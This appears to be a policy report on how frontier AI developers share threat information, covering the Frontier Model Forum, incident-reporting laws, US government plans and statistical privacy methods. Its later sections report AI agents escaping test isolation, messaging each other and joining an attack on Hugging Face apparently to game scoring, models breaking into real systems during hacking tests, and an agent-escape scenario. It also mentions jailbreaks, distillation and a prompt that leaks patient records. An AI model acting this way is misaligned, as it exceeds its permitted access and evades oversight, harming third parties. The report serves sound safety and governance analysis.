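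The agreement also limits what recipients may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats
- monitoring systems for misuse
- strengthening safeguards
- finding and repairing the firm's own weaknesses
- planning for incidents
- testing models
- safety research
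- writing internal safety policies
- making models safer during development

A developer that receives a jailbreak could therefore generate thousands of similar prompts and train its model to refuse them, but it would not be allowed to use a rival's report on a new capability to plan a better product. CI-ISAC has a similar rule, and this one is just as hard to enforce, because a researcher who has read about a rival's new capability can't forget it when the firm plans its next model.

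The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that let members speak candidly while protecting their intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Its public accounts omit the text of the agreement, whether reports carry the sender's name, how long the Forum keeps them, and what happens to a member that leaks one. The founder of a similar body would most want to know the penalties for leaking, because the group is so small.

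### Who belongs and who runs it

A firm that wants to join the Frontier Model Forum must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company can qualify with a model that is several months behind the best.

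The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026, when its executive director listed them for a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's home page has listed only the four founders, but this is no sign that anyone has left, because the list appeared alongside a report from April 2025, nearly a year after Amazon and Meta had joined. In the second half of 2026, the Forum published a system for rating jailbreaks with supporting statements from every member except Meta. This is not good evidence that Meta has left either, since members need not endorse every publication.

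The members control the Forum through its board, as FS-ISAC's members do, but most of the Forum's directors work on policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer among the directors. FS-ISAC's chair, by contrast, runs information security at a bank. Some of the Forum's directors represent their companies to governments, though the Forum itself has a policy against lobbying. To exchange information, the Forum brings together the members' technical teams.

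Member fees pay for the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which had to cover research and work on safety practices as well as the exchange. Six members need far less administration than FS-ISAC's thousands, but a budget this size can't pay for many analysts.

### The first year's results

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, giving as examples security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. None of these examples is a capability of concern. This fits the guess that members use that category least, but the Forum may have preferred not to describe such reports in public.

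The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance on dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus infects cells, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The guidance covers how models should answer such prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and comes with data for testing the models. Members could hardly have built this from public sources alone, because publishing a good collection of dangerous prompts would help attackers. It is probably the best sign so far that the exchange produces something no single firm would have.

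In May the Frontier Model Forum called the first year promising and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no examples that an outsider could check. It also did not say how many reports were shared, how many led a recipient to change something, or whether all six firms contributed. Its description would also fit an exchange in which two members supply nearly everything. The Forum could publish a yearly total and the share of reports that recipients acted on without revealing much about any one member.

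The Forum planned to extend the exchange to other frontier developers on a trial basis and to explore sharing with governments. Adding members would bring more warnings, but the six current members would have to decide whether they trust each new one with information about weaknesses they haven't fixed.

### Copying models through their outputs

The clearest example of a threat common to American developers is adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its answers. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. Meserole told Congress that an unauthorised copy is dangerous because it acquires much of the original's ability but not its safeguards. If its makers release it openly, anybody can use it to plan an attack without being refused.

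Several members of the Frontier Model Forum gave warnings in the same month. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee about the problem and Google's threat analysts published a report on it. Anthropic followed on 23 February, the same day that the Forum published a brief called "Adversarial Distillation" (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications*). In September, American developers were still warning the authorities about increasingly sophisticated copying, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). These warnings went to the public or to officials, and it is not publicly known how much the firms have told each other about particular accounts.

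The developers have good reason to share. A copier that loses its accounts at one developer can open new ones at another, so a warning is valuable to the recipient. Sending one also does the developer little harm, because a list of suspicious accounts reveals nothing about its next model. In the worked example's terms, *b* is high and *c* is low. But sharing is a limited defence. Martindale reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. A copier that buys old conversations may never open an account, so the developers would have nothing to block.

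Sharing warnings can also create legal problems. Suppose Anthropic warns the other five that a company is copying models, and all six close its accounts. If the company is actually an honest start-up, it has lost access to most of the best American models at once, and its lawyers may call this a boycott, which the 2015 sharing law's antitrust exemption would not cover. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law, especially on distillation. A center could lower the risk by circulating the evidence and letting each firm decide separately how to respond.

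### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May brief argues that people often confuse information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a developer notices an intruder copying the files that contain its best model. Its engineers respond to the incident by cutting the connection and working out how the intruder got in. The developer shares information by telling other developers which addresses the intruder used, so that they can search their own systems. If the theft meets a legal definition, the developer must also report the incident by sending a formal notice to an authority.

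The three laws that matter most to frontier developers now are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The duty under New York's law has not started yet.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty starts** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
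| **Who receives the report** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

A voluntary code of practice makes the European deadline more precise. A developer that follows the code sends its first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious security breach, within ten days of a death, and within 15 days of most other serious harm.

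How the rules define an incident matters more than how quickly they require a report. Under California's law, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, while the European code treats the theft itself as a serious breach. If hackers stole a developer's best model, the developer could therefore have to report it to the EU within a week, but to California only if the theft hurt someone. California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

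None of these laws replaces an ISAC. A report to California's emergency office does not go to the other developers, who may be facing the same intruder at the same time. The office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but that will be too late to warn them.

The Frontier Model Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It warns that firms will say less to each other if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report. Voluntary sharing of near misses is reasonable, since the aviation industry also learns a great deal from events that nobody has to report. But the Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition. If near misses go only into a private exchange among six firms, governments and the public will learn about them only when the firms choose to disclose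 them.

### The AI-ISAC that Washington proposed

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for artificial intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. The ISAC would share information on AI-related security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

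Six months later the center was still only a plan. At an industry event on 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Officials were considering several options and wanted the right balance between government and industry leadership, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen didn't want to copy something that companies already had, or to get the center so wrong that they would later build "a separate, parallel group".

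They already had one to some extent, because the Forum's agreement was almost a year old by then. When Meserole listed the existing channels for Congress in June, he named the Forum's exchange, developers' private arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the established ISACs, but not an AI-ISAC.

### The coordination group and the task force

An executive order in June 2026 produced two other arrangements. One is a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found. The White House announced it in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer whose model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use can warn the hospitals through the group, and two developers can avoid both spending weeks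 on the same flaw. The group includes makers of open-source models, but the White House cyber director did not say which companies belong.

The government's group deals mostly with weaknesses that AI finds in ordinary software, such as an old flaw in a hospital's database. Under their agreement, the Forum's members also discuss weaknesses in the AI models themselves, such as jailbreaks.

The other arrangement lets the government review frontier models under a voluntary framework. The companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful ones. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and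 the tests behind that decision may be classified. Secrecy may be necessary for tests of hacking ability, but a developer that was not at the meeting has no way to prepare for the review.

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. CISA, which was helping to plan the AI-ISAC, had no visible part in the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

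The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. One of its vice chairs, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

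The system would call for much more reporting than California's law does. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such an event would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California unless it pointed to a much larger danger, but an early-warning system should catch odd behaviour like this.

The planned system falls between the Forum's definitions of sharing and reporting. Particular events would prompt reports, which would go only from companies to the government. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders relied on pressure, warning companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". A month later the task force was discussing how to get companies to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. It will need to choose between these approaches. AI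 companies have no promise like the one that protects airlines in ASIAS.

The task force's influence also depends on an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed and drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nvidia and SpaceX do not belong to the Forum, so a warning sent only to its members would miss them. Microsoft and Amazon would miss a warning sent only to the six companies at the meeting.

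At that meeting the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date. An auditor could give outsiders some confidence that a company detects its own incidents, which a sharing body can't check from the reports it receives. But each company would hire its own auditor, so there might be nobody who sees patterns across all the companies.

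### Two more plans from industry

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight. They are modeling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. If SAFA gets similar powers, it should not also run a confidential exchange, or developers would face the same problem that utilities have with NERC.

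The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed an exchange called SAFE. Despite the similar name, it is separate from SAFA.

### Does AI need its own ISAC?

IT-ISAC, the information-technology center, opposes a separate AI-ISAC. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom-made malware. An ISAC is useful partly because it looks at all the threats to its members together and tells them which matter most. Sectors also differ, so a hospital and a power company may need different advice about the same attack. The government can already send any intelligence it has on AI-driven threats to the existing centers. IT-ISAC has forums for AI threats, and the centers share such information with each other through their national council.

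This argument is strong for attacks that use AI against ordinary organisations. A bank responds to a convincing fake invoice in much the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. A new center would also need money, staff and trust, which the existing centers took years to acquire. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. Both witnesses could be right, even though they were defending organisations that a new center might compete with.

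The argument is much weaker when the AI model itself is under attack. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule appointments, and someone finds a prompt that makes the agent send out patients' records. The health sector's ISAC can tell hospitals to switch the agent off, but only the developer can fix the model. The same prompt may also work on other developers' models in banks, schools and courts. The government gave a similar reason for its plan, saying that AI security cuts across every sector. No sector's center has all the affected customers as members, and most have none of the developers.

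Outsiders who find such flaws also have trouble getting them fixed. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute how serious they are, set their own timelines for fixes, and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave has unusually good access to developers as the leader of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of them before release, so a researcher with no contacts presumably fares worse.

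The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* partly addresses this by scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they unlock, how wide a range of tasks they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. A developer that called a jailbreak minor would at least have to explain the low score. But the framework covers only cyberattacks, developers helped to write it, and it sets no deadline for repairs. The Forum still has to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

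The best solution is probably for existing ISACs to handle attacks that use AI, and for a body that includes all the major developers and accepts reports from outsiders to handle flaws in models. The Forum could become that body if it admitted more firms and let researchers and the sector ISACs submit reports. If it stays a private exchange among six companies, the case for a separate AI-ISAC gets stronger.

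### Whether anyone models where AI is heading

Almost all these arrangements collect information about past events or what models can already do. The Forum's category of capabilities comes closest to covering future developments, because a developer may know what its unreleased model can do months before the public does. But forecasting is not explicitly listed among the nine permitted uses. A member might consider a forecast to be safety research, but its lawyers might disagree.

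Meserole's testimony shows why forecasts would be useful. He told Congress that the newest models' hacking skills had surprised officials but should not have, because they were in line with a long trend. As evidence, he cited researchers who had studied scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems. In early 2025, when the best score was about 60%, they predicted a score of 87% a year later. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%.

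That is a good forecast, and the researchers made it without the Forum's exchange. It also shows the limits of working from outside, because a power company can't tell from a score on a software test when attackers will be able to break into its network. Developers have better evidence, such as the results of unreleased models on harder tests, but no known arrangement combines that evidence across firms. The task force has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which may include forecasts, but a single report can't stay current when models change every few months.

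| Arrangement | What it collects | From whom | For whom | Does it model where AI is heading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FMF agreement** | Weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | The same six | Not among its permitted uses |
| **Incident-reporting laws** | Serious incidents | Developers of the most capable models | State and EU authorities | No |
| **AI-ISAC (proposed)** | AI-related security threats | AI companies and government | All critical infrastructure sectors | Not part of the proposal |
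| **Coordination group** | Software flaws that AI systems find | AI developers and providers of essential services | The participants and government | No |
| **Federal model review** | Access to frontier models | Developers that agree to it | Government and unnamed "trusted partners" | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| **Task force's early-warning system (planned)** | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | AI companies | Government | No, though a separate report on AI risk is due |

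## Protecting each firm's data when only a few take part

To model where AI is heading, a neutral body would need figures that developers keep secret, such as how much computing power each one uses. It could promise to publish only totals. With only six developers, that may not keep each firm's figure secret, because each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

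### What a total gives away

Suppose six developers report their computing use in an agreed unit. The table gives two invented versions of the industry. In both, the body publishes only the total.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lopsided industry** | 60 | 30 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| **More even industry** | 40 | 30 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 100 |

In the lopsided industry, B subtracts its own 30 from the total of 100 and knows that A used at most 70. A actually used 60, so B's estimate is too high by the 10 that the four small firms used, which is 17% of A's true figure. B can make a closer estimate if it knows roughly how small the other firms are.

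Of A's rivals, B can estimate A's figure most closely because it has the most to subtract from the total. C can subtract only its own 4, so it learns that A used at most 96.

National statistical offices face the same problem when a few companies dominate an industry. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a handbook on protecting published statistics, recommends a test called the p-percent rule. Take the total and remove the two largest contributions. The total is unsafe if what remains is less than p percent of the largest contribution:

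X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Here X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest. At p = 20, the lopsided industry needs at least 12 units left over to hide A's figure, and it has only 10, so it fails. The more even industry needs 8 and has 30, so it passes. B can still work out that A used at most 70, but that is 75% above the true 40. Since both industries have the same total, readers can't tell from that figure whether it is safe, so somebody has to run the test on the individual figures before the total is published.

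Simpler rules can miss the problem. Statistical offices often require at least three contributors, and both industries meet that minimum with six each. But both would have fallen outside the old antitrust safety zone, which limited any one contributor to 25%.

SDCTools also says the office must keep its value of p secret. If the body published the total and B knew that p was 20, B could conclude that A used at most 58.3, because any higher figure would have failed the test. That limit is much closer to 40 than 70 is.

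Even a total that passes is safe only if B works alone and knows little about the other firms. If B, C, D and E pooled their figures, they would know that A used at most 44. A company that sold chips to all four might be able to work this out without any collusion. B could also use public information, such as announcements of new data centers, to estimate the combined use of C, D, E and F. If its estimate were accurate to within 20%, it would know A's figure to within 6 units, or 15%.

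The body can sometimes publish an unsafe total if the exposed firm agrees. In the lopsided industry, if A accepts the risk, the test has to protect B instead, and the total passes because the 10 units left over are more than 20% of B's 30. A founder could ask for this permission in the member agreement, although the largest developer has the most to lose by giving it.

### When a firm joins or leaves

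Two totals that are each safe to publish can together reveal one firm's figure. Suppose five developers report a combined 100 units for 2026. A sixth joins, and the body reissues the 2026 figure as 118. Anyone who reads both figures knows that the newcomer used 18. Statisticians call this differencing. If the body waits and adds the newcomer only in the 2027 total, growth at the other five hides the newcomer's exact figure, but a reader who can estimate that growth can still get close to it.

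The same subtraction works when a total is published with some of its parts. In an example from SDCTools, an office publishes a sector's production as 56,600 and two of its three parts as 47,600 and 8,002. It hides the third part to protect a firm, but any reader can work out that it is 998, so the office has to hide one of the other parts as well.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar weakness in systems that train an AI model on data from many users. If a different random selection of users takes part in each round, and their contributions change little between rounds, the operator can reconstruct every user's contribution from the totals. The number of rounds this takes grows only in proportion to the number of users. The paper proposes choosing the participants so that no combination of totals isolates fewer than a set number of users.

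A body for AI developers could apply this by admitting firms in groups of at least three, because in a pair each newcomer could subtract its own figure from the pair's total and learn the other's. The body would still have to run the p-percent test on each group's combined figure. In an industry this small, the body might wait years for three suitable firms to join at once.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

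Secure aggregation computes a total without revealing the individual figures to anyone, including the body that organises the exchange. Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed it for banks in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011), after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, during which regulators lacked data on how much risk firms were taking.

In their example, three banks hold the secret numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each bank privately gives each of the others a random number. It then adds the numbers it received to its secret, subtracts the ones it gave, and publishes the result. The arithmetic wraps around at 3, as the hours on a clock do at 12.

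| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret number** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Random numbers received** | +1.4 | +4.3 | +4.4 |
| **Random numbers given away** | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| **Published result** | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The published results look random, but they add up to 3.6, which wraps around to 0.6, the correct total. The random numbers cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version for mobile phones that still works if up to a third of them drop out halfway.

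These methods protect members if someone hacks the body or bribes its staff, because the body never holds the individual figures. But they don't change the total, so B would still receive the figure 100 and subtract its own 30. Bonawitz and colleagues say their method hides everything "except what is learnable from the aggregate value itself". *Secure Aggregation with an Oblivious Server* (2023) gives an example in which the sum reveals every input. Similarly, if one firm could only answer 0 or 100, a second 0 or 10, and a third 0 or 1, a total of 101 could arise in only one way. The paper proposes hiding the sum from the central server and giving it only to the participants, which doesn't help when the participants are rivals.

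When several participants train a model together, the combined result can reveal more about each one's data if there are fewer of them. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this leak in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* In one experiment, it fell below 5% of the information in a batch of data once there were 20 participants. Their formula puts the upper limit on the leak about three and a half to four times higher for six participants than for 20. The formula assumes that everyone's data are statistically alike, so it probably understates the leak in an industry where one firm is 60 times the size of another.

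In 2020 six firms used SCRAM, a platform built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to add up their losses from cybersecurity failures. The platform computed on encrypted figures, and each firm had to help decrypt the result, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. MIT News reported that three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million. The firms could use this finding to decide what to fix first.

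In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 large members of an unnamed ISAO. The firms reported how well they had implemented 22 security measures and what their incidents had cost between January 2021 and June 2023. The average incident cost $145,000, and the average expected loss was $9,280 per firm per year. These averages imply only about four incidents in total. A firm that had suffered one could therefore subtract its own loss from the implied total and learn a lot about the other three, so having 25 participants gave much less protection than it seems to.

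Magrefty (2024), in the MIT thesis *Advancing SCRAM*, showed mathematically that the platform's totals reveal sensitive information about individual firms. He also found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two new ones. The first groups similar values and publishes only summaries of each group. The second turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and has firms randomise some of their answers, so that no single answer proves anything about the firm that gave it. In a simple version, each firm tosses a coin, tells the truth on heads, and on tails lets a second toss decide its answer. With six firms, the resulting estimate of how many would truthfully say yes is typically off by about two firms.

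Encryption also makes mistakes harder to catch. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm in the original SCRAM project had formatted its data wrongly, which harmed the analysis. Reynolds and colleagues added an automatic check before upload, but they still could not inspect or clean the individual figures. The method also cannot stop a firm from lying. Abbe and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to lie when their figures stay private. That seems right for a firm that only fears exposure, but a developer that wants its rivals to underestimate the industry's progress would still have a reason to lie.

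### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what the total itself reveals about any one participant. The body adds a random number, called noise, to each result before publishing it. The noise must be large enough to limit how much a change in one participant's data can alter the probability of any published result. A parameter called epsilon sets that limit. At epsilon = 1, changing one participant's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, while at epsilon = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times.

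The Survey Statistician (2026) explains the guarantee in terms of a statistical test. Suppose a rival wants to know whether A used 60 units or none, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that A used 60. At epsilon = 1, the rival has at most a 14% chance of detecting the 60 units if A did use them, even if the rival knows every other firm's figure.

The amount of noise this guarantee requires depends on how much one firm could change the total. In the usual method, the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its scale is the largest possible change divided by epsilon. If each developer can report anything from 0 to 60, the scale at epsilon = 1 is 60, and the standard deviation is 60 × √2, or about 85. The true total is only 100, so about 9% of the time the body would publish a negative number for the industry's computing use.

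With 7,000 firms of the same average size, the total would be about 117,000, and the same noise would hardly matter. This helps explain why the method suits the US Census Bureau and large technology companies, which the federal standards agency NIST lists as successful users. In March 2025, NIST published its final guidance on judging such systems, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues.

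In practice, data from six developers would need even more noise. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy (2025), in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, point out that the body must set the range from what firms could report, not from what they did report. If the range went up to 100, the standard deviation of the noise would be 141. Each further result from the same data also weakens the protection.

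Clark and colleagues worked through a survey asking firms what share of their computers had the latest security update. With 100 firms and epsilon = 1, the published average would usually be within three percentage points of the truth. With ten firms, the added noise is ten times larger. Raising epsilon to 10 restores accuracy, but then someone who knows nine of the answers can make a very good guess at the tenth.

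They also describe a harm that noise can't prevent. If no firm has updated any of its computers, even a noisy average will be close to zero, and everyone will know that every firm did badly. They suggest asking a different question, such as how many firms have updated more than half of their computers. A firm in the lower group could then claim to have updated 49%. With six developers, though, the noise at epsilon = 1 would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a true count of three could easily come out as one or five.

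### A secure room

The remaining option is for developers to send their raw figures to a few vetted analysts, who would work on computers with no internet connection and could not take copies out. Before anything left the room, someone other than the analysts would check whether a rival could use it to work out a firm's figures. MITRE plays a similar role for the airlines in ASIAS.

Unlike encrypted addition, a human analyst can notice when one developer reports the number of chips it owns and another reports the hours its chips ran, and can ask for comparable figures. The analyst can also run the p-percent test, which requires knowing the largest contributions. In principle the firms could run that test under encryption too, since Abbe and colleagues note that such methods can compute any function, though often much less efficiently.

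The analyst can often publish a range instead of a total. For the lopsided industry, the p-percent rule requires the upper end of the range to be at least 102. A range of 75 to 125 easily meets that, because B could conclude only that A used at most 95. The body should fix its ranges in advance, since a range centered on the true total would reveal that total as its midpoint. It could also publish a trend, such as "total use roughly doubled", but if A accounts for 60% of the total, that trend mostly describes A.

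In *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, Ritchie explains that when checking such results before release, some offices treat a minimum number of contributors as a hard limit, while others treat it as a starting point for discussion. A hard minimum of ten would block every figure from a group of six, so a body for frontier developers would have to rely on judgement. Its decisions would then be harder to predict, and a developer might reasonably ask to see a draft before publication.

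A secure room is vulnerable because it holds all the data in one place. A spy could learn more by recruiting one analyst than by breaking into a single developer's systems, and a court could order the body to hand over whatever it had kept. Outsiders also can't check a published judgement against the evidence. An analysis server reduces some of these risks. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* defines it as a server where users can run an analysis on stored data and see the results, but not the data. Analysts might use one for routine work and enter the room only when a result looked wrong.

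### Which AI data to pool

Counts of past events are the easiest AI data to pool. Developers could use secure aggregation to total the accounts they closed for copying models, or the attempted break-ins they detected. These counts reveal little about a firm's next product, so a rival that worked out one firm's count would gain less from it. The body should still publish the totals rarely, keep the same group of firms in each series, and check that no single developer supplies most of a total.

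Security spending and computing use are riskier. A total may be safe if the firms' figures are fairly similar, but an analyst has to look at the individual figures to check, and should publish a wide range if one or two firms dominate. With only six participants, differential privacy is a poor choice for either measure.

Training plans, forecasts and test results from unreleased models need a trusted analyst. They are hard to add up, because each developer runs its own tests and defines success its own way. The most important answer also often comes from a single firm. If a government asks what the most capable unreleased model can do, the answer describes one developer's model, and encryption can't hide that answer while also giving it to the government. An analyst could instead report that at least one model will probably be able to break into well-defended networks within a year, without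 naming the developer or giving a release date. Rivals might still guess which developer it was, but they would learn much less than they would from its test results.

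## Setting up a neutral body to model and analyse advanced AI

An analyst trusted with several developers' secrets needs an organisation to work for, and no organisation yet does this work permanently. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has come closest. During 2026 its staff studied confidential data from several developers, mostly one company at a time, on terms they had to negotiate with each. Their experience is the best guide to what a permanent body could find out and what obstacles it would face.

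### The questions it would answer

The body would make estimates that no developer or outsider can make alone, starting with how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. If this brings the next model sooner, a power company, for example, has less time to strengthen its defences than past trends suggest.

Companies' own figures for productivity gains from AI are hard to interpret. METR (2026) noted in July that staff had reported gains of about four times in one source and two times in another, and that Anthropic's programmers were merging eight times as many lines of code. Even a real eightfold gain in coding speed could have a small effect on the overall speed of research. If coding takes 30% of a researcher's time, the job now takes 0.7 + 0.3/8, or 74%, of the time it took before, so the researcher is only 1.36 times as fast.

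One firm's data can also mislead about the industry. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure was only 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason in writing before they answer, and Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain a year later. To choose between these explanations, an analyst would need both firms' training methods, computing budgets and dates.

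The body would also count serious incidents and near misses. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while assembling data for METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

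All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Any other customers of that partner may have had the same trouble, but Anthropic can't tell whether they did from its own transcripts.

The most severe events haven't happened yet, so the body would have to work through scenarios. In one scenario, agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) escape from one developer's test and get into software that four developers use. If each developer has an independent 50% chance of noticing within a day, there is a 94% chance that at least one does. If all four rely on the same monitoring tool, and it catches the agents either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is only 50%. Each developer knows which tool it uses, but not which tools the others use.

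### What METR could and could not settle

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

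The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They got much of this only by going back to OpenAI for more. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then expanded and revised their report significantly.

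Their agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also could not run the model most involved, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they caught some of its mistakes only after a while.

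OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators said that no other important information was missing, apart from omissions noted in the report. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

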